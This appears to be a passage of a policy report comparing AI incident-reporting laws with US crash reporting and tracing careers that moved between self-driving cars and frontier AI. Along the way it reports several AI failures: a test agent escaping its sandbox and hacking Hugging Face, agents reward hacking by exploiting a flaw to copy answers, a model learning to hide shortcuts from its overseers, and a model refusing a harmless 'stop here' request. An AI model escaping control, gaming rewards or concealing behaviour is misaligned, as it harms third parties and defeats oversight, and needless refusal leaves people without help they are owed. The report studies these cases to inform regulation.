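The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

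The first three categories therefore require actual harm. One injured person is enough for the first and third, but an incident that damages only property has to exceed California's threshold of $1 billion. NHTSA requires a report when a robotaxi does more than about $1,000 of damage.

The condition attached to stolen weights is particularly odd, because this category doesn't apply until someone is injured. A thief might run a stolen model for months before that happens, and officials would want to know about the theft during that time. SB 53's whistleblower section defines the same term more broadly, to include stolen weights that lead only to property damage, but that definition doesn't apply to the reporting duty.

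In the report, the developer gives the date of the event, explains why it qualifies, describes it in a "short and plain statement" and says whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

### The rules compared

| | Standing General Order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | June 2021 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
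| **Trigger** | A crash with the automation on in the last 30 seconds, if it is serious enough | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Serious harm, a serious cybersecurity breach or disruption of critical infrastructure that a model led to |
| **Deadline** | Five days, or the 15th of the next month for minor crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
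| **Recipient** | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| **Maximum penalty** | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
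| **What the public sees** | Individual reports, with up to three items withheld | An anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | An anonymised annual summary from January 2028 | An anonymised annual summary by January 2029 | The code requires no publication |

The 24-hour reports go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

New York and Illinois use California's four categories almost word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York first passed a different version, then replaced it with one closer to California's. California's law was also a model for Illinois's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

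The state laws differ more over when the reporting period starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so the developer can spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies before the period begins. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also start the period once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Standing General Order is stricter still, since a company must report a crash even if it has only read about it in the news.

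The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Under NHTSA's order, the potential fine for one missing crash report passes $1 million after 36 days. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. In all three states, the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

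#### The European version

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines. A company that knows or reasonably suspects its model was responsible has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

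The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed, and describe any related pattern of near misses. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company must say in its report what it doesn't yet know, but doesn't have to find it out at once. NHTSA's order similarly calls for an early report that the company later corrects.

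The code is voluntary, but the reporting duty in the AI Act is mandatory. Latham & Watkins points out that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway.

### Where lawmakers got the idea

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, and asked three academics to recommend an approach to AI policy. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the following June. They devoted a chapter to "adverse event reporting", a term they note usually refers to medicine and public health.

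In the chapter's examples, doctors and patients report bad reactions to vaccines, airlines report incidents to the NTSB, and companies report cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity agency. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially through a system that NASA runs. The chapter mentions cars only in half a sentence and a footnote, which say that NHTSA collects reports of vehicle defects. It doesn't mention the Standing General Order, which is a different system.

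SB 53 took much of its reasoning from this work. The legislature's findings credit the academics' working group and closely repeat some of its principles. Bommasani and colleagues had written that adverse event reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of AI". The legislature changed "adverse event" to "incident" and kept most of the other wording. Its findings don't mention cars or any other industry. According to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025), the bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

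The deadlines also have precedents in other industries. New York's Department of Financial Services already gave banks and insurers 72 hours to report cybersecurity incidents, and SB 1047 would have set the same limit for AI. The EU's deadlines of two, ten and 15 days match those in its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which allows two days for serious threats to public health and ten for deaths. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the code's section on incidents cites only the AI Act. MS Law Group likens Illinois's rules to the laws that require companies to disclose data breaches.

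AI incident reporting and crash reporting therefore seem to share an origin in older reporting systems. California's lawmakers drew on the systems used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Researchers such as Abraham and colleagues have used California's collision reports to study AI incidents, but they published after SB 53 passed.

### The escape from OpenAI's test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED reported that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe further victims, including a customer of the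 cloud company Modal Labs.

California said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI ruled out the first three of the four categories, which left only deception. It thought the breach might meet some parts of that definition but doubted that it met them all. An agent can escape from a test by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and a developer can argue that one hack doesn't show a greater risk of mass casualties.

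Other officials had to get information in other ways. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August.

The incident also changed the politics of reporting. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) and "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

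SB 1047 would probably have covered the hack. It defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had asked for, even if no one was injured. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan, takes a similar approach. It keeps SB 53's categories but counts any loss of control or unauthorised access to weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

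### Working through the Anthropic intrusion

In a second incident, a developer was the victim. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. eSecurity Planet described the dispute in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

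On these facts, Anthropic had nothing to report under SB 53:

1. **Weights.** The agents didn't reach any, and nobody was hurt. Either fact rules out the first category.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** An autonomous cyberattack can qualify, but only if it causes damage on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.
3. **Loss of control.** Nobody was killed or injured, and the agents were apparently doing what Cathedral wanted.
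4. **Deception.** Cathedral's agents may have fooled Anthropic's security systems, but this category is about a model deceiving its own developer to escape that developer's oversight.

New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, but they would have led to the same result. The Frontier Act would have too, because the agents didn't touch the weights.

The EU code is harder to apply because it covers a serious cybersecurity breach only if the company's own model led to it, so the duty to report depends on which model Cathedral's agents were running. If they ran on another company's model, that company might have had to report the breach within five days. If they ran on Claude, Anthropic would have been the victim and might also have had to report the breach. NHTSA's order similarly requires the company behind the automated car to file the report, even when the damage is to someone else's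 car.

Even then, the breach would have to count as serious, and Anthropic could dispute that it does. It could also point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and that the Act's definitions take precedence over the code's.

Small changes to the facts give different results:

| Event | The three state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter business systems but don't reach the weights (Anthropic, October 2026) | No report | A report only if a covered model led to the breach and the breach was serious |
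| Thieves copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | A report within five days |
| Thieves copy the weights and use the model in an attack that injures someone | A report | A report |
| An agent escapes a test and hacks another company (OpenAI, July 2026) | Probably no report | Probably a report within five days |

In the Anthropic case, privacy law may have done more to require a report than any of these rules. If the exposed records included Europeans' personal data, EU data protection law generally gave Anthropic 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk. But a privacy regulator would ask about the customers and employees, not about what the agents could do.

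### Should the threshold be lower?

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that events as severe as the July hack can go unreported under all three state laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious ones.

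Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because reporting systems in other fields had collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. Anthropic's sandbox tests suggest how this could happen with AI. If developers had to report every time an agent used a password it shouldn't have, regulators might receive many reports about harmless mistakes.

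But Bommasani and colleagues also wanted agencies to review the criteria often and suggested giving the agencies authority to expand the list. California started with a narrow list but didn't include a way to add to it. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to three definitions about which models and companies the law covers, but the definition of "critical safety incident" isn't one of them. New York's and Illinois's annual reports can at least include recommendations for changing their laws. NHTSA has amended its order three times without new legislation from Congress.

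A lower threshold would also need clearer terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. NHTSA mostly avoids this by using events that are easy to recognise, such as an airbag deploying or a vehicle needing a tow. An AI regulator could likewise list events such as weights leaving secure storage or an agent gaining access to another organisation's computers. The July hack would have met the second test without anyone having to argue about catastrophic risk.

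To avoid sending the regulator too many reports at once, a state could copy NHTSA's separate deadlines and have developers report serious AI incidents within days and minor ones in a monthly list.

### Secrecy

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's first summary of these reports isn't due until January 2027, so there is no official count yet of those filed in the law's first year. The summary may not reveal much, since the state must anonymise and combine the incidents. If there were only one or two, the state would have difficulty describing them usefully without identifying the company.

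The legislature justified keeping reports confidential by arguing that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This argument is stronger for AI than for cars, because a description of how an agent broke into a server could help someone else do it, while a report of a robotaxi hitting a van is unlikely to help anyone cause a crash. Confidentiality can also encourage people to report, which is one reason NASA offers it to pilots.

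Neither argument requires permanent secrecy. Security researchers routinely wait until a company has fixed a flaw before publishing the details, and a state could do the same with incident reports. New York and California could also publish individual reports, as NHTSA does, and include the developer's name, the date and the kind of harm but leave out the technical method.

Secrecy also makes it harder to notice a missing report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so it depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. After Cruise's crash, the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and in July Hugging Face itself noticed the attack. If an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's systems, there may be nobody outside the company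 who sees it.

SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who report dangers and letting members of the public report incidents. Large developers must also send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential too, but they could give officials a reason to ask questions before anyone is hurt.

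### Missing measures of use

None of the AI laws requires incident reports to state how much people used the model, so California's summaries won't show whether a rise in incidents comes from worse models or more use.

The Standing General Order has the same gap, but researchers can partly fill it with the mileage that companies report to California. No equivalent public record exists for AI agents. Developers could give regulators a confidential figure, such as the number of hours their agents ran, but comparisons would still be difficult for the same reasons as with interruption rates.

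The lack of a rate matters less for the rarest and most serious incidents. Regulators didn't need to know Cruise's mileage to learn from the San Francisco crash that its software could miss a person underneath the car. A measure of use would matter much more if the states started collecting reports of minor incidents and near misses.

### The burden on developers

Bommasani and colleagues argued that incident reporting costs companies less than most other regulation, because companies only have to do the work when something goes wrong. But it can be expensive for governments. The paper cites an estimate that administering mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

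SB 53 places very little burden on developers because its reporting threshold is so high and its form so short. The complaint about burden is stronger when applied to the state and EU rules together. From January 2027, one serious incident could require separate reports to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the European AI Office, on different deadlines. If the federal government adopts a reporting standard that is at least as strict, all three states can accept compliance with it instead.

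### System cards and the Paris Call

Developers also disclose incidents voluntarily, sometimes in more detail than the state laws require. According to Axios, OpenAI's investigation of the July hack found that training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools didn't work. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it used a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Other developers could use these details to check their own training, but SB 53's four-item form would not have required OpenAI to provide them.

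A system card is a less reliable source on incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and they can do this in a system card. But the law doesn't require them to list incidents there, and a card published with a model can't cover what goes wrong afterwards. Anthropic used a separate document to describe the four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A company that discloses incidents voluntarily can also choose what to leave out, as Cruise did when it spoke to journalists.

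On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

Shared alerts could still warn rival developers, who may be running similar agents with the same weakness. The state laws don't do this. California may pass an incident report to the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't provide for sending it to other developers. Frontier developers have the same commercial reason to keep quiet as self-driving car companies, and without a deadline, a signatory could wait until it had finished its own investigation before warning anyone. Google and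 Meta, which both offer agents to the public, didn't sign, and neither did the United States or China.

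## Who moved between the two fields, and why?

Tracing people's careers can uncover borrowing that was never cited, but only a few people have well-documented careers in both self-driving cars and frontier AI. Heidy Khlaaf and Anca Dragan worked on making frontier models safe. Andrej Karpathy mainly brought skill in training neural networks, which a developer would want even if it didn't care how car companies manage safety.

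### Heidy Khlaaf and the hazards of Codex

Khlaaf worked at Adelard, the consultancy whose safety case templates Goemans and colleagues adapted, before she proposed giving AI systems an operational design domain (ODD). In GitHub's *Leader spotlight* (2019), an interview from her time at Adelard, she singled out a project called TIGARS, which studied how engineers could justify trusting the first self-driving cars.

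Khlaaf co-wrote the project's report, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). It recommended that companies develop the safety argument alongside the car and add monitors so that the car relies less on its learned components. The report criticized a popular measure of robustness, which checks whether small changes to one input alter a network's answer, because it provided no real evidence that the whole car was robust. The report also found that much machine learning software was written in Python, for which engineers had no analysis tools based on mathematical proof.

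OpenAI employed Khlaaf as a senior systems safety engineer from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. Khlaaf's team carried out a hazard analysis of Codex, a language model OpenAI was developing to write computer code from English descriptions. OpenAI summarised the findings in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which cites the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson on identifying risk factors.

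*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the method in more detail. Engineers usually apply hazard analysis to systems whose failures they understand fairly well. Nobody understood Codex that well, so the team first had to find out what it could do.

To do this, the team adapted ideas from formal specification, the practice of describing in mathematical language what a program must do. Khlaaf knew the subject from her doctorate on automatically proving that programs behave correctly over time. The team graded requests by how much the user left Codex to work out and by the kind of reasoning the code needed. Codex did well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could follow a simple rule such as never dividing by zero, but it failed when several processes had to run at once without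 interfering with each other. Python was again a problem, because Codex wrote in it and other languages that are hard to verify, so the team couldn't easily use proofs to check its code.

The team then used these results to rate each hazard. They also considered whether a harm would fall mainly on one group of people, which a rating of likelihood and severity alone would miss.

Khlaaf had worked on cars before she brought hazard analysis to OpenAI, but she and her colleagues credited the method to safety-critical systems in general, so both fields drew it from a common source. She could also have learned it outside the car industry, since the AI Now Institute, where she is now chief AI scientist, lists her safety audits of systems ranging from drones to nuclear power plants. Her operational design domain (ODD) proposal is a documented borrowing, because she named automated driving as its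 source.

The institute also calls Khlaaf's Codex framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs". As her employer, the institute may be overstating her influence, and developers could have arrived at capability tests by themselves. If they did copy the framework, they copied only part of it. Khlaaf's team tested capabilities to inform a hazard analysis. The York researchers complain, among other things, that developers writing frontier safety cases start from a list of capabilities and skip that analysis.

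#### From employee to critic

By 2023 Khlaaf had moved to the security firm Trail of Bits and was criticising how AI researchers used her field's methods. Part of her complaint was that they confused safety with security. Security protects a system from attackers, while safety protects people and their surroundings from the system. A method for anticipating the theft of a model's weights is therefore not enough to find out whether the model gives patients dangerous advice.

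Khlaaf blamed the separation between professions for some of these mistakes. Safety engineers don't write down much of what they know about when a technique applies, so researchers who find the technique in a paper may never learn its limits. If she is right, a developer can learn more by hiring a safety engineer than by reading safety papers, and it matters more that few moves between the fields are documented.

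She joined the AI Now Institute in 2024 and has since become more critical. The podcast *Computer Says Kill* presents her argument that the AI industry is redefining and narrowing safety engineering. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, she told *Nature* that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the attack well before it reached the company's data, according to the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. She said this with the benefit of hindsight, but it fits her view that developers neglect methods other industries already use.

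### Anca Dragan and what to optimise

Dragan was already working full-time as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, when Waymo offered her work, so she suggested consulting part-time. In Waymo's August 2019 interview, *Why Some Give and Take Could Help Self-Driving Cars Negotiate*, she said she chose Waymo because its technology was the most advanced. Her research was about how cars and people influence each other, and a company whose cars still had trouble detecting objects wouldn't have been ready for it.

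A car that ignores its influence on other drivers can get stuck trying to merge into heavy traffic, waiting for a gap that never appears. Dragan and her colleagues at Berkeley modelled what happens when the car starts to move over and another driver slows down to let it in. They described each driver by the trade-offs that person makes, such as between arriving quickly and avoiding risk, and tried to infer those trade-offs from the person's driving.

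At first this didn't work, since aggressive and considerate drivers look much the same on a clear road. The researchers then gave the car a small incentive to gather information. The car would edge towards the next lane and return if the other driver didn't slow down. At a four-way stop, it would inch forward to see whether anyone let it go.

Dragan is now director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's profile page, *Anca Dragan*. In the abstract of her July 2025 talk, *What to optimize for*, she describes working on a robot's arm as a doctoral student, then on virtual assistants and self-driving cars at Berkeley and Waymo, and now on Gemini, Google's main AI model. In each case, engineers train a system to get a better score, but she cared more about what the score should measure. Her lab studied how a system can do what people want without unintended side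 effects, and she says this experience is proving useful at Google DeepMind.

In 2026 she co-wrote Google's account of the training run in which a model penalised for shortcuts learned to stop mentioning them. The developers had optimised for the wrong thing. Engineers could make a similar mistake with a self-driving car if they rewarded smooth braking and the car learned to brake too late.

Most of this is alignment by Khlaaf's definitions, because it concerns what people want a system to do. The interest in side effects is closer to safety engineering. Neither the interview nor the abstract mentions safety cases, operational domains or incident reports. Google DeepMind requires safety cases for its most capable models, but Dragan's account doesn't connect that requirement with Waymo.

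She said that Waymo had changed her mind about testing. As a researcher, she had thought that generating the car's behaviour was the hard part, and she was surprised by how difficult testing and simulation were. She also praised the company's attention to safety, though on a company blog that linked to its job openings.

### Andrej Karpathy and the march of nines

Karpathy moved between the fields in both directions. He was a founding member of OpenAI and left for Tesla in 2017, where he led the computer vision team behind Autopilot, which is a driver assistance system, not an automated driving system (ADS). He left Tesla in 2022, returned to OpenAI for a time, and then started an education company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) reported his move to Anthropic that May.

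Andrej Karpathy works at Anthropic on pre-training, the huge training runs that give Claude most of its knowledge. He is also helping to start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. In Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he said he expected the next few years of language model research to be "especially formative" and wanted to return to research and development, but he didn't mention cars or safety.

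In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he got a lot of his intuitions from self-driving, which he had worked on at Tesla. In about 2014, a friend who worked on what became Waymo arranged a ride for him around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. He thought the product was close to ready, but it took many more years. He said he is now "very unimpressed by demos".

Andrej Karpathy described the work of turning a demonstration into a product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and each additional nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there.

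The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only 37% of its tasks. At 99.9% it will complete 90%, and at 99.99% it will complete 99%. These figures are too low because agents can often notice a mistake and undo it, but they show why an impressive demonstration may be a poor guide to everyday use.

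Karpathy thought that important software needs as much care as driving, because a mistake in it can leak millions of people's personal data. Patel noted that a human driver makes a mistake only about once in seven years, which would be a hard standard for a coding agent to meet, and added that an agent would do the equivalent of seven years' work in much less time. But he also suggested that language models already have the general understanding of the world that car engineers spent years building, so moving them into a new job might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models already had so much of this understanding, because they still had many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical.

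Some of the interview soon became outdated. Karpathy compared the coding agents of the time to schoolchildren, but by the following May he said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December as he tested the limits of the newest models. The argument about nines has held up better, because more capable agents will also be given longer tasks, with more steps that can go wrong.

Karpathy also pointed out that robotaxis without drivers still relied on people, some of whom now work in remote centres where passengers can't see them. He said he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation, but asked who the equivalent hidden workers would be for other kinds of AI. A published rate of human intervention could help answer this, though Karpathy didn't propose one. He used his experience at Tesla mostly to argue that AI would spread gradually.

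### York, Scale AI and the standards committees

Some institutions came to work in both fields without anyone changing jobs. The University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, ran the programme that helped pay for TIGARS and later became York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. York's researchers had worked on car safety for years before that. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 paper by Ibrahim Habli and Robert Palin on safety cases for cars, and a 2013 paper they both worked on about the role of safety cases under ISO 26262. Palin, who works at Jaguar Land Rover, also co-wrote the 2026 study.

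Habli later helped write the BIG argument and York's critique of frontier safety cases. His career shows why resemblance between the fields can be misleading. He applied the safety case to cars and then to language models, but he took it from a tradition older than both fields.

Scale AI began by labelling data for self-driving car companies. Its workers would, for example, outline the pedestrians in a photograph so that a network could learn to recognise them. It later hired people to write and rate answers for training language models. Its ties to the car industry were close. In Scale AI's *Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo Discusses Data-centric AI*, its then chief executive, Alexandr Wang, hosted Waymo's co-chief executive at a company event. Scale AI brought a way of organising large numbers of human labellers from one field to the other. Developers can use the resulting labels to teach a model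 to refuse dangerous requests, but organising labellers is a way of producing training data, and is closer to Karpathy's skills than to Khlaaf's.

Standards committees bring together people from different industries. Khlaaf sits on SC 42, the international committee for AI standards. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that committees were duplicating each other's work on autonomous vehicles, and that software companies were entering the business without knowing the established standards. They recommended an introductory guide for newcomers, and frontier developers would probably benefit from one too.

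One idea seems to have passed from AI research to cars this way. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, includes a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines in terms of human values and what people intend the system to do. It suggests methods such as writing down the values a system should follow and reward modelling, in which engineers train one model to score another's behaviour. Language model developers use both methods, but this strong resemblance doesn't establish how the idea reached the committee that wrote the specification.

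### Waymo's use of Gemini

Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, and technology has moved between them. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a foundation model with two parts. One combines data from cameras, lidar and radar to react quickly. The other is slower and interprets unusual scenes, and Waymo trained it using Gemini. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the faster part might classify the road as usable, while the slower part can signal that the car should turn around.

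Waymo's full foundation model is too large to run in a car, so the company uses it to train smaller "student" models that imitate it, a technique that language model developers also use. Versions of the foundation model also power the simulator in which the driving software practises and the "Critic", which searches recordings for bad driving.

Waymo contrasted its approach with unnamed AI applications that "optimize for capability first and layer on safety later". But its own system relies partly on a general-purpose model from its sister company, so an engineer writing Waymo's safety case would have to explain why a model that wasn't designed for driving is acceptable in a car.

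In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* reported that vision-language models, which can interpret images and text, are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness. Waymo uses them only to give the driving system "hints". A separate validation layer checks every planned path against traffic law and physical limits, and can reject it.

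Waymo's validation layer resembles the monitors that Bloomfield and colleagues recommended in 2020. However, Waymo describes the layer as AI-based too, so it may be harder to verify than the conventional software that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer as a last line of defence. Bloomfield and colleagues also warned against assuming that parts of a system will fail independently. Waymo introduced the Critic so that the driving software wouldn't be "grading its own homework", but built both from the same foundation model. If that model hasn't learned to recognise a hazard, the driving software may miss it and the Critic may then miss the mistake. Waymo's reports from passengers and communities should catch some of these cases.

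Frontier developers have a similar problem when they use one AI model to judge another, as Anthropic did when it had Claude decide which of Claude's own tasks had succeeded. Waymo can at least compare the Critic's judgements with its crash record. Waymo's posts are promotional and leave out most of the evidence, but they show that the company treats a language model as an untrusted adviser.

### Language models that control the car

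Other groups have gone further and let a language model choose what the car does. Feakins and colleagues tested one such system, Talk2Drive, which academic researchers had published as open-source software. A speech recognition program turns a passenger's words into text, and a language model chooses a command for the car, such as stopping or changing lanes.

They gave each of four language models 30 spoken requests, ten each for motorway driving, intersections and parking. The table gives the delay between the request and the command, and how far a car would travel in that time at 35 mph.

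| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance during the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 29 metres |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 48 metres |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 57 metres |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds (language model only) | 105 seconds | 274 metres |

A car travelling at 35 mph that brakes hard after a half-second delay stops in roughly 25 metres. Even with the fastest model, the car would usually have travelled further than that before receiving the command, and with Gemini's longest delay it would have gone about a mile. Gemini was slow because it reasons before it answers, which makes models better at many other tasks. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters if the passenger asks to go to a stadium, but it could matter a great deal if the passenger has seen a child in the road.

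When someone said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it couldn't assist with that request, and the car kept moving. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models sometimes refuse harmless ones too, a mistake that is merely annoying in a chatbot.

In another test, the passenger asked the car to slow down and move to the right. The speech recognition program produced no text, and the system, which was using Claude, moved to the left lane. The researchers spoke each request aloud for every model, so the models didn't all receive the same text. This mistake started before Claude was involved, but the system as a whole still failed, since a car shouldn't change lanes in response to an empty message.

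The study's accuracy scores are less useful. The models agreed with a simple set of keyword rules between 57% and 70% of the time, but the rules were sometimes wrong. The rules' answer to "Please speed up", for example, was a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues say they measured agreement, not correctness, and that 30 requests can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

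They also drew a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for one hazard, delayed steering. One branch covered slow responses, which they assessed under ISO 21448, and the other covered misaligned behaviour, under ISO/PAS 8800. Neither branch was complete. Faster models could fix the first, and developers have already replaced all four models in the study. The second is harder for a carmaker to fix because it can't inspect how a frontier developer trained the model. It can instruct the model how to behave, but the researchers found little evidence that such instructions are reliable enough for a safety-critical system.

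York's researchers and Waymo agree that language models are too slow to control a car directly. Waymo's design avoids this problem by not using the language model for immediate control. The York study is more useful for understanding what happens when engineers connect a general-purpose model to the controls without a design like Waymo's.

### Why did people move?

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people have moved between self-driving cars and frontier AI. The evidence consists of individual cases, mostly well-known people whose careers are easy to trace. Cruise once had about 4,000 employees, and dozens of them could have joined AI developers without any press coverage.

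The best-documented closures of self-driving companies don't very well support the popular explanation that people changed fields because they needed work, since in each case another company wanted the engineers for cars. When Argo AI shut down, Ford rehired 550 of its engineers to work on driver assistance (Balakrishnan, 2023, *Multibillion-dollar AI boom threatens to bypass self-driving vehicle startups*). When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, it planned to bring the technical staff in-house to work on automation for its own cars (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). Aurora bought Uber's self-driving unit.

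When Apple cancelled its car project in February 2024, Bloomberg reported that many of the team would move to the company's generative AI work. This is good evidence that closing a car project can send people into AI, but they stayed at the same company, and it isn't clear how many of them worked on safety.

The explanation also doesn't fit any of the three careers described here. Khlaaf joined OpenAI before these closures. Karpathy left Tesla and Dragan left Waymo, and both companies stayed in business.

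Money may have mattered more. In the first quarter of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, venture capital investment in AI companies rose by 43% to $22.7 billion, while the value of deals in the mobility sector fell by nearly 55%. Andrew Miller, an adviser on urban transport, told Balakrishnan that rising interest rates had hurt car startups at the same time. Investors could fund both fields when interest rates were low, but now they had to choose, and language models didn't need slow testing on public roads.

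These figures are limited evidence of why people changed fields, because the mobility sector includes electric vehicles and scooters, and investment is at best an indirect sign of where people work. The boom can't explain Khlaaf's move to OpenAI, which happened two years before ChatGPT. It could have influenced Dragan and Karpathy, though neither gave it as a reason.

Shared methods better explain why the engineers moved. Karpathy worked on neural networks at Tesla and still does at Anthropic, and Dragan describes her whole career as work on a single question. Waymo reports that its driving models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, improving predictably with more data and computing power. An engineer who understands one kind of model can therefore be useful to a company that builds the other. But safety practices were harder to transfer than skills in training models,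 because they depend on a company's procedures and its regulators.

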